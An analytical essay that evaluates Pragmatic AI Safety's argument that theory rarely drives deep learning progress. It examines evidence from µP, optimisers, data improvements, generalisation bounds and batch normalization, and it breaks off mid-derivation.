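# Pragmatic AI Safety's claim that theory rarely drives deep learning progress

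## What the 2022 post argues

Pragmatic AI Safety (PAIS) is an approach to reducing catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed in a 2022 series of posts of the same name. In "A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field", the second of the five posts listed on the series page, they claim that mathematical theory has given deep learning little usable guidance and that its progress comes from experiment. They take this as a reason to expect more from experimental research on safety than from attempts to derive or prove safety mathematically.

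Deep learning means training neural networks, which turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, step by step to reduce error on a collection of examples. People still have to decide how to arrange the layers, which measure of error to reduce and how large each adjustment should be. Woodside uses "theory" to mean mathematical derivation or proof about learning systems, and at its best, people could use it to make those decisions. In empirical work, a researcher proposes a method, runs it and judges it by measured results, usually on a benchmark, a test that many groups share. The track record Hendrycks and Woodside cite is almost entirely about capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does so safely.

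When the series appeared, Hendrycks was in the last year of a PhD at UC Berkeley and Woodside was on leave from an undergraduate degree at Yale. Hendrycks knew first-hand how the field advances, having devised the GELU, a function that many neural networks apply inside their layers. The two ask safety researchers to copy the working habits of machine learning researchers, such as breaking a large problem into measurable pieces, and to avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety. They also call for attention to incentives, regulation and safety culture.

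The debate over theory predates the series. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) recounts how Ali Rahimi used an award speech at the 2017 NIPS conference to complain that machine learning had become "alchemy", a set of tricks that work but that nobody understands well. Yann LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them. He added that a preference for provable methods had done real harm, because it led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked, but there was no mathematical guarantee that their training would converge. LeCun still urged Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied wanting mathematics for its own sake and said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems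 that a newcomer could learn from. Both men wanted better understanding, but they disagreed about how worrying it was that practice had moved ahead of it.

In January 2022, in *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt described a dispute among safety researchers between an "Engineering" camp, which starts from faults in existing systems, and a "Philosophy" camp, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. He thought most machine learning researchers underrated the Philosophy approach, and that the Philosophy camp underrated data. His "Philosophy" category is broader than mathematical theory, but the two overlap in the work Hendrycks and Woodside were discussing. In their opening post, they say older safety research centred on "math and theory", dealt with strictly futuristic risks, and had made little progress.

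### The argument in four premises

Hendrycks and Woodside do not number their steps. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Theory has not produced the methods or the guidance behind deep learning's progress.
2. The cause lies in the problem itself, and not in too little effort by theorists.
3. Making an AI system safe means shaping the same kind of system that capabilities researchers shape.
4. Iterative engineering (building, testing and correcting in many rounds) can make such systems safe.

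Conclusion: empirical safety research is the better bet.

Premises 1 and 2 are in the second post of Pragmatic AI Safety. It says of deep learning, "We have few theories, and the theories we do have provide limited guidance." It also says that computer vision "is not an applied mathematics problem" and that researchers must accept whichever paradigm works. The opening post says that deep learning "resists" the precise, universal mathematical descriptions that some safety approaches prefer.

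The posts are less explicit about why the claim extends to safety. The opening post gives part of the reasoning, which is that safety involves technical AI problems and the machine learning community has the best record of solving those. The fourth post calls mathematical guarantees of safety the ideal outcome but predicts that they will be very hard to obtain in engineering sciences like deep learning, and refers readers to the earlier posts for the reason. Woodside states the whole inference most plainly in a comment replying to Morgan Rogers's objection that the record on capabilities is irrelevant to safety.

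Leopold Aschenbrenner reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He was sceptical of Paul Christiano's attempt to use mathematics to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. "Basically all deep learning progress has been empirical," he wrote, and he expected progress on alignment to be empirical too. He was extrapolating from the track record, while Hendrycks and Woodside also give a reason for it to continue in premise 2. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how well they support that premise.

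In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside base a research agenda on this conclusion, limited to problems "amenable to empirical ML research". It includes honesty in AI models, aversion to gaining power, and adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes. They concede that no model had human-level adversarial robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits. This is in tension with premise 4, since researchers had been attacking that problem with the iterative, benchmark-driven methods the series recommends.

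### The evidence in the post

The post's longest example is the history of computer vision, the field that tries to make computers interpret images. In the 1980s researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, probabilistic modelling, control theory and optimisation. Statistical learning returned in the 1990s, visual recognition improved markedly in the 2000s, and deep learning took over in the 2010s. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that many extremely able people worked on the mathematical approach for years and failed because vision was the wrong kind of problem for it.

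The history of image recognition supports the post's claim. The claim applies much less well to three-dimensional reconstruction, the task of recovering a scene's shape and the camera's position from photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *VGGT* that visual geometry still played a major role in reconstruction. Their own network had few built-in geometric assumptions and often beat the geometric methods. It did even better when they added bundle adjustment, a classical procedure that refines camera positions and 3D points together until they fit the images.

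A year later Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Ω*, trained a successor on more than fifteen times as many labelled scenes and set new best results on six benchmarks. This trend favours Hendrycks and Woodside's claim, but the work still relies on geometry. The team labelled its training videos partly with COLMAP, a standard program for classical reconstruction, and filtered the labels with geometric checks. The network's outputs (rotation, translation, field of view and depth) are also geometric quantities. A learned network can therefore replace a mathematical solution and still depend on mathematics to label its training data and define the problem.

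Comparing 1980s mathematics with 2010s networks also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the resources, because large datasets and massive computing power arrived in the same decade as deep learning's success, according to the authors' timeline. The older programme also involved more than mathematics. In *Vision Introductory Comments*, the mathematician David Mumford describes a field of engineers, computer scientists, statisticians, psychologists, biologists and mathematicians. The history is good evidence for premise 1 in one large area but weak evidence for premise 2.

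Pragmatic AI Safety gives the example of someone who wants a robot to deliver mail and starts with differential geometry, which it calls "overtheorizing" because the task does not require it. The example is fair but proves little, because it assumes what is in dispute, which is whether the task at hand requires the mathematics. A slide from 1995, reproduced in the post, is more useful. Its maker argued, correctly and in advance, that object detection did not need many of the subtasks researchers then thought relevant. The post also cites the decline of "good old-fashioned AI", which relied on explicit symbols and search. Those programs were mostly built by hand, and few came out of theorems, so their decline is more relevant to the choice between hand-design and learning than to the choice between proof and experiment.

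Hendrycks and Woodside then distinguish natural science, which explains phenomena through controlled experiments, from engineering science, which invents things through intuition and tinkering. They place deep learning mostly in engineering and note that explanation often follows invention, as when the telescope (1608) preceded optics (1650) and the steam engine (1695) preceded thermodynamics (1824). LeCun had used the same pairs in 2017.

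Some of the listed examples don't clearly show technology preceding theory. LeCun counts the aeroplane as older than the theory of flight, while Hendrycks and Woodside date aerodynamics to 1757, about a century and a half before powered flight. They date the computer to 1941, but Alan Turing had described a universal computing machine mathematically in 1936. Even where the technology came first, theory followed and engineers used it. This pattern is a reason to be patient with a young field, and it doesn't support the idea that deep learning will remain without a theory. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that engineers need some theory, such as a sailboat builder's knowledge that wind pushes things, but that is "theory" in a far looser sense than Woodside's proofs.

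The post also points to findings that did not last. Its example is the choice of loss (the measure of error that training reduces) for networks that predict pixel values. With a prediction ŷ and a true value y, the l1 loss adds up |ŷ − y| and the l2 loss adds up (ŷ − y)², so an error of 10 counts ten times as much as an error of 1 under l1 and a hundred times as much under l2. The post reports that l1 once worked noticeably better but more recently did not. It cites no experiments, but the pattern is easy to find elsewhere. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained their network's camera predictions with the Huber loss, which behaves like l2 for small errors and l1 for large ones. For the network's 2026 successor, they found plain l1 more stable.

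From such cases Hendrycks and Woodside infer that if observations in deep learning are fragile, theories about them must be more so. This inference is doubtful, because a correct explanation of why one loss beats another would predict when the order reverses, which a table of results cannot do. Fragility also counts against experimental safety work. In the same post they describe "tsunamis" that wipe out whole families of methods, and they doubt that anyone who cared about safety in the late 2000s could have developed a technique that would still be useful. They think datasets, research communities and safety culture do survive, but this is a narrower defence of empirical work than their conclusion needs.

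The 2022 post argues that some methods remain unexplained even in hindsight. Its examples include residual connections ("Why do residual connections work?") and mixing fractal images into training data. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer passes on x + F(x) instead of F(x), and networks with many layers train far better with it. By 2022 researchers had offered partial explanations of residual connections, such as that error signals reach the early layers more easily, and the fact that a question was still open in 2022 is not evidence that it has no answer. Still, residual connections came before their explanations, which is what premise 1 requires.

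Hendrycks and Woodside's last piece of evidence is that most leading researchers from before deep learning lost their standing. They say this happened because these researchers' skills in mathematics, optimisation and statistics were of little use in the new field. They name Jitendra Malik and Trevor Darrell, who had worked on recognising patterns in images, as exceptions, but don't count how many researchers made the transition. They conclude more generally that excellence in one niche rarely carries over to another, and mention Michael Jordan's attempt at baseball. If that is right, we would expect the same decline whatever the older researchers had been good at.

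Pragmatic AI Safety says that conference reviewers reward theory, which "these days usually is anticorrelated with ultimate impact". This claim is stronger than the support offered for it, which includes no figures. The omission is odd because the post contains many citation statistics, such as that the top 1% of papers from 2016 at twelve conferences received 52.7% of the citations. The post could have compared the theoretical and empirical papers in that group, although the result would have needed careful interpretation because citations, as it acknowledges, track influence on the empirical community.

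### Three strengths of the claim

Three claims of different strength are easy to confuse: that theory has rarely driven progress in deep learning, that it cannot do so, and that it is not worth funding.

The post supports its historical claim, that theory has rarely led progress in deep learning, reasonably well. A distinction from Windows on Theory's *ML Theory with bad drawings* (2021) makes the claim more precise. Theory can be prescriptive, giving proofs of concept or ruling out directions before anyone tries them, or descriptive, explaining existing experimental results. Hendrycks and Woodside mainly deny that theory has succeeded prescriptively, though they also complain that papers claiming to explain generalisation (good performance on data a network did not train on) appear every year without settling the question. Some theorists agree with the historical claim. Daniel Kunin, who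 works on a physics-like theory of training, says in Imbue's *Learning mechanics* that deep learning "has historically been driven mostly by trial and error".

Pragmatic AI Safety is inconsistent about whether theory cannot lead deep learning progress or just hasn't done so yet. It says that deep learning progress is "currently" not well formulated as applied mathematics, and that even PhD students in theory will admit that theory has "not (yet)" produced insights anyone can act on. But its summary is unqualified: "Math cannot solve a problem that isn't a math problem." Hendrycks took something close to this firmer position in his 2024 textbook, where the *Conclusion* to the complex-systems chapter warns against treating AI safety as a mathematical puzzle with a permanent solution. A record of failure can make it more likely that theory cannot lead, but it can't prove it. A single clear success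 would refute that claim, though it could still be true that theory rarely leads. The obvious candidate is µP, a set of mathematical rules for carrying training settings from small networks to large ones. Other fields have also gone from lacking useful theory to having it. Windows on Theory, for example, likens cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman to alchemy.

Pragmatic AI Safety also names an exception to its rule. Larger transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, consistently perform better, and this regularity has held up where others have not. The post credits the Chinchilla project with using measured scaling laws, which relate performance to computing power, model size and data, to get better results by training a smaller model on more data with similar computing power. Wang and colleagues found a similar regularity for reconstruction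 in 2026, with error falling roughly as a power law as they enlarged the model from 0.2 to 10 billion parameters and the data from a few thousand sequences to two million. Researchers found these laws by measurement, so they are not theory in Woodside's sense. They do show that deep learning has stable quantitative regularities for a theory to explain, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it has no structure mathematics can describe.

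Hendrycks and Woodside do not claim that theory isn't worth funding. They warn that "throwing lots of resources" at a problem as applied mathematics will fail if the problem is of another kind, and they clearly prefer other kinds of research. But they call PAIS "complementary" and want it pursued alongside existing approaches. In the third post they argue for spreading research across many directions. In the fourth they argue that work that starts from an all-powerful superintelligence and asks for a proof of safety should not be the only approach in the portfolio.

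## Has mathematics changed how networks are trained?

To test premise 1, we need to say what it would mean for theory to have "driven" a method. Almost every method contains some mathematics, and someone can usually explain a successful one mathematically afterwards, so a loose standard would credit theory with everything. A fairer standard has three parts:

1. **Priority:** the derivation came before the method.
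2. **Need:** trial and error would probably not have found the method soon.
3. **Advantage:** the method beat well-tuned rivals at scale.

We can tell from dates whether the theory came before the training method, and from measurements whether the method works better than the alternatives. We can only guess whether people would have found the method without the theory, so any answer to that question is tentative.

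### µP and the learning rate

µP, short for maximal update parameterization, concerns hyperparameters, the training settings that people choose, and above all the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves at each step. Nobody can afford to train a very large model many times to find the best rate, so engineers tune a small model and guess. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, called the results of such guessing "hit-or-miss at best". When they widened a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The small network's best rate gave very bad results on the large one.

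The reason is that the effects of a training update add up faster than those of random starting weights as a network gets wider. A unit in a hidden layer (one between input and output) computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the n units below it, where n is the width. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Engineers already correct for this by starting with weights of size about 1/√n. A training update changes each weight according to the input that the weight multiplies, so on that same input the n changes all push the sum the same way, and their total effect grows as n.

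Adam, the standard optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the error signal. One step therefore changes the unit's output by about

learning rate × n × typical input size.

Suppose the width is 256, the inputs have size 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. A unit's output then changes by 0.256. In a network 32 times wider, at width 8,192, the same rate changes the output by 8.192, which is enough to overwhelm its previous value. Dividing the rate by 32, to about 0.00003, brings the change back to 0.256. So with Adam, hidden-layer learning rates should scale as 1/width.

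The full analysis applies this reasoning to every layer at once and lets the width go to infinity. It requires that each layer's outputs, and the changes training makes to them, neither explode nor shrink to nothing. With Adam, this means the input layer keeps its learning rate, while the hidden and output layers have theirs divided by the width. The output layer's initial weights must also have a variance proportional to 1/width², instead of the usual 1/width. Yang and colleagues point out that lowering the learning rate of the whole network enough to stop the final outputs from exploding would leave a wide language model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, almost untrained.

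In this case, the theory came first. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the infinite-width limit for a simpler optimiser in an earlier paper. *Tensor Programs V* then extended the rule, µP, to Adam and turned it into a procedure in which researchers set up the large model in µP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large one.

The team tried the procedure on progressively larger models. On a translation task, they tuned a network of 4 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and copied the settings to one of 40 million. They repeated the search 25 times, and the median translation score was 35.33, compared with 35.00 when they used the same computing power to tune the larger network directly. Training diverged when they copied settings without µP. For BERT-large, a language model of 350 million parameters, they tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter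 model. The search used about as much computing power as training BERT-large once, and it lowered test loss from 1.731 to 1.683.

Their largest test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and then used them to train the large one. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a re-run with the original settings, and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the two runs differed in more than their settings. The re-run mistakenly used a different form of attention (the mechanism that relates words to each other), and the µP model trained at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the lower one. The µP model also did worse than the re-run at predicting the last word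 of a passage after seeing several examples (74.7% against 77.1%). The evidence that µP greatly reduces the compute needed for tuning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better models.

### Later tests of µP

Developers adopted µP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon and Cohere models among those trained with variants of it. The paper also says that Meta used an in-house technique, MetaP, for Llama 4, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it was trained with µP. The GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI.

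Kosson and colleagues also found that µP's derivation does not correctly explain why µP works. The 1/width rule assumes that updates align with a layer's inputs more closely than the weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. When they measured this factor while training LLaMA-style language models, it initially depended on width, as the theory predicts, but soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, the rule makes a wide network's updates too small.

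Weight decay rescues it by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Growth from updates and shrinkage from decay eventually balance, and the size of an update relative to the weights then settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ).

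If engineers divide η by 32 in the network that is 32 times wider and leave λ alone, relative updates end up √32, or about 5.7, times smaller than in the narrow network. If they also multiply λ by 32, the product ηλ stays the same and so do the relative updates. Several groups had already found by experiment that the second recipe, known as independent weight decay, transfers learning rates better. Kosson and colleagues explained that it does so because it cancels µP's rule after the early part of training. µP then only gives wide networks a gentler start, and the team could largely reproduce this benefit with a stronger warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value.

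This weakens µP as an example of theory leading practice. The derivation led people to a useful rule, but part of the rule's success came from a setting that Yang and colleagues had classed as regularization, a guard against overfitting, and had not expected to transfer. They also wrote that it was theoretically unclear why the best learning rate should settle at a much smaller width than the loss does, which has to happen for the procedure to save money. On the other hand, Kosson and colleagues diagnosed the problem with a mathematical model of relative updates, not by sweeping settings.

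Another objection is that nobody needed the heavy mathematics. *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response to a 2026 paper defending deep learning theory, argues that people can derive rules like µP from experiments or simple toy models, and adds that the engineers its author talked to had not found such theories useful for language models. The point about toy models is right. *Tensor Programs V* itself contains one, a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = VᵀUx, where U and V are columns of n weights. After one ordinary training step, the network's output includes a term proportional to UᵀU, which is a sum of n squares and so grows in proportion to n. Scaling V's learning rate by 1/n removes the growth.

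But this calculation is a derivation, so it is still theory in Woodside's sense. It shows that a page of algebra might have been enough, which is a criticism of the more elaborate theory, not of derivation in general.

The point about experiments is more damaging because it bears on whether the theory was needed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, published two years before *Tensor Programs V*, lists a learning rate of 0.0006 for the smallest model (width 768) and 0.00006 for the largest (width 12,288), so the rate fell 10-fold as the width rose 16-fold. Depth and batch size (the amount of data per step) also changed, so this doesn't measure the width rule, but engineers had clearly learned that bigger models need lower rates. They had not learned to treat each layer separately, which would have been harder to find by search because each layer type multiplies the number of combinations. Even here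 a simpler recipe exists. Kosson and colleagues cite work by Everett and colleagues (2024), who kept the standard setup, scaled only the learning rates layer by layer, and did as well as full µP or better.

µP came first, and tuning with it takes less compute. Without theory, the field would probably have found the rule eventually, but some years later. This is enough to refute the claim that theory *cannot* guide practice in deep learning, but not the claim that it rarely does.

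### Optimisers

Optimisers are a natural place to look for further cases, because optimisation is an old branch of mathematics with many theorems. Adam provides mixed evidence. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof was wrong, and gave simple convex problems on which Adam fails to converge.

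"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" gives an example with a single number x between −1 and 1. On one step in three, the slope of the error is a large positive number, say 3, and on the other two it is −1. The slopes add up to +1 over each cycle, so x should move down to −1. With certain settings, Adam moves it up to +1, the worst possible answer. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent slope sizes, so it shrinks the rare large step in the right direction, and the large slope then soon fades from the average. The repair, AMSGrad, uses the largest average so far, so the divisor never falls.

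AMSGrad restored the guarantee, but practitioners mostly kept using Adam, which had become popular despite its faulty proof. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's account very well. But part of Adam's design did come from theory, although the theory covered problems much simpler than neural networks. Kingma and Ba combined ideas from RMSProp, a rule of thumb that Geoffrey Hinton taught in a lecture course, with ideas from AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer had developed in 2011 together with an analysis of its worst-case performance.

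Shampoo, from 2018, belongs to the same family. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Shampoo multiplies a layer's whole table of updates by matrices that account for how the weights interact. Its designers proved a guarantee for convex problems. Schedule-Free, from 2024, was also derived from convex theory. It replaces the usual planned decline in the learning rate with a form of averaging of the weights over the course of training.

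AlgoPerf was a competition that timed how long each entry took to reach a fixed level of performance on a set of standard tasks. A distributed version of Shampoo won the part in which entrants could tune their settings for each task, and a Schedule-Free version of AdamW won the part in which they could not. These results support theory on priority and, at the competition's scale, on advantage. But the models were far smaller than frontier language models, and the winning Shampoo entry also relied on practical additions, such as using Adam's step lengths.

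Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, has had the most success in large models. For each hidden layer, it takes the matrix of accumulated updates and makes its singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches different directions) roughly equal, so that a few directions don't dominate. This step can be derived as the update that, to a first approximation, reduces the error fastest when we limit how much the matrix can stretch any input. Shampoo without its running averages gives nearly the same update.

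The rest of Muon came more from trial and error. Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Jordan and colleagues apply a short polynomial formula five times. They tuned its coefficients for speed and accepted singular values that are only roughly 1. They developed the method largely by trying to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in record time.

In 2025 Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5. MuonClip includes a cap that Moonshot added after attention scores grew out of control in larger runs. According to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, the MuonClip run had no sudden jumps in loss over 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and Muon's gain over AdamW was about a factor of two.

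That factor is probably too high as a general estimate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers, including AdamW, after carefully tuning each one. Methods that multiply updates by matrices, such as Muon, were the fastest, but their lead shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times AdamW's speed at 0.1 billion parameters to only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Many earlier claims of larger speed-ups had relied on poorly tuned baselines. The trend may not hold up to a trillion parameters, and Moonshot evidently judged Muon worth using at that scale. Still, the evidence that Muon has been adopted is better than the evidence that it has a large advantage, and the effects of its derivation and its tuning are too hard to separate to credit theory alone.

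### Where the larger gains came from

Even if we give theory full credit for µP and half the credit for Muon, these are small parts of the total progress. The switch from LSTMs, an older type of network for text, to transformers brought a much larger gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which transformers needed about 6 times less computing power than LSTMs for the same performance at 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times less at 10¹⁷. The projected gain at the scale of the original 2017 transformer was about 91 times. The transformer's designers arrived at it by building and testing, with no theorem to show that it would scale this well.

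Data may matter even more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models and training methods, including optimisers, initial weights and learning rates, cut it by a factor of 3.7.

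People improve training data mainly by experiment. One recent method trains a classifier to predict which documents will help a model and keeps only those documents. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past data improvements are the kind automated researchers could simply test.

Patel and Han's experiment probably undervalues contributions like µP. It stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, and they argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made much larger training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore describes small models and doesn't measure the shares of theory and experiment in frontier progress.

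Developers' descriptions mostly support premise 1. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presents model development as "building a hill-climbing machine", a system for making changes, measuring them and keeping what works. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says the work of optimising for a particular combination of hardware and model size never ends, because the combination keeps changing. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count the transfer of settings from small to large models among theory's practical benefits, but agree that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

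### The gains of 2026

The most recent progress is the hardest to attribute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the pretraining loss of successive OpenAI models, a measure of how well they predict unseen text before any further training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these figures. On their measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

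A change of this size could have ordinary causes, though it could also reflect a theoretical breakthrough. In the forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with scaling up its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had spare computing power to use. gw offers this as the default hypothesis and does not claim to have shown it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is consistent with a backlog of unapplied research. It also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though its author doubts this.

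Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for tasks such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on it.

The two companies' loss curves show how much their models improved but not how researchers found the improvements, so they can't show whether theory or experiment was responsible. More revealing evidence exists, but it is confidential. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove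 information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

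## Can deep learning be explained mathematically?

According to premise 2, theory has failed because of the nature of deep learning. The best evidence for this comes from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that most people expected to explain deep learning. This field mainly studies why a model that fits its training examples also does well on new ones. Its usual explanation is a generalisation bound, a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data.

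### Why the classical bounds fail

Leaving out constants, a typical bound holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples and has the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √(d/n).

n is the number of examples, and d measures the complexity of the class of models, roughly how many different patterns the class could fit. For a simple class with d = 10 and 50,000 examples, the last term is about 0.014, so a model that gets 2% of its training examples wrong should get at most about 3.4% of new ones wrong. For a large network with d = 1,000,000, the term is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is still true but doesn't rule out any error rate for this network. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

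An obvious fix is to look for a smaller d, assuming that trained networks behave as if they came from a much simpler class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one, so the images no longer predicted the labels. A network with about 1.65 million weights still fitted every random label. When trained on the true labels, the same network fitted all of them too, and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. After training on random labels, it classified 9.78% correctly, which is about chance.

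The result was similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though the team had not adjusted any training settings for the new task.

An explanation based only on the network and the training procedure must predict the same gap between training and test accuracy for true and random labels, because neither changed. But the gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. This rules out explanations based on the standard measures of complexity, including VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. It also rules out explanations based on uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's result depends on any one example. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws the same conclusion,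 arguing that if the networks effectively came from a simple class, they would have failed to fit the random labels.

Regularization does not explain the difference either. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the usual methods of preventing overfitting on ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

One result in the same paper is awkward for premise 2. A much simpler method, which amounts to solving one large system of linear equations, fitted every MNIST training label exactly and misclassified only 1.2% of new digits. Complexity-based bounds also work poorly for this method, so the problem lies at least partly in the bounds rather than in deep networks.

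Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights, for example on how far training moved them from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They measured that ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8. These results came from training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

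They then proved that in some settings no bound of this type can work. The bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires training error and true error to be close for every model that training might produce, on nearly every possible dataset. In their simplest counterexample, each data point combines a weak signal, which gives its class, with random noise in a very large number of coordinates. The model learns the signal but also memorises the noise. On a training example, the signal contributes about 4 to the output and the memorised noise about 32, both in the right direction. A new example has different noise, which contributes almost nothing, so the signal determines the output and the model classifies the example correctly.

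If we reverse the noise in every training example, the new dataset is just as probable as the original, but the noise now contributes about −32, for a total of −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this dataset too, so it guarantees almost nothing, even though the classifier does very well on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units.

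The LessWrong post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* concludes that a successful explanation must depend on the training algorithm and the data much more closely than these bounds do, and that nobody has found one. This supports premise 2, because an established body of mathematics failed for reasons that more work along the same lines would not fix. But the result covers only one technique. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence might work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay, and they suggest other tools. Their result is also itself theory, and researchers learned from it which kind of explanation to stop looking for.

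### An explanation that experiments overturned

Batch normalization remained in use after its original explanation lost support. It rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples to have mean 0 and variance 1, which makes training faster and more stable. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, arguing that each update to one layer shifts the inputs of the next and that normalization helps by reducing these shifts.

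In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues reintroduced shifts in the layers' inputs by adding noise after the normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The noisy networks trained almost as well as ordinary normalized ones, and better than networks without normalization, whose layers had more stable inputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that the original motivation for batch normalization "seems not to be a valid explanation", but still teaches the method as useful.

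Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so that training can safely take larger steps. They proved this under simplifying conditions. They also tried three other ways of normalizing, which smoothed the error without stabilizing the inputs, and all three worked about as well as batch normalization. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggested a different or additional cause, that the method separates the length of a weight vector from its direction.

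Hendrycks and Woodside's complaint about fragile explanations fits this history, but Ioffe and Szegedy's account was an informal conjecture, so we can learn little about mathematical derivation from its failure. The account that replaced it was more mathematical and passed a test that the first one failed.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, who accept that theory plays little role in everyday practice, argued in April 2026 that a different kind of theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics. It gives up guarantees for the worst case and tries to predict averages over many weights and examples, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. They offer five lines of evidence:

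- People can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without non-linear steps, for instance, learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
- Networks become easier to analyse when their width or depth goes to infinity.
- Some overall quantities follow simple laws, such as the scaling laws for loss.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, as with µP.
- Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

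The "edge of stability" is one of the simple laws. Take a single weight x and a bowl-shaped error ½sx², where s is the curvature, or sharpness, of the bowl. The slope at x is sx, so a training step with learning rate η moves the weight to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

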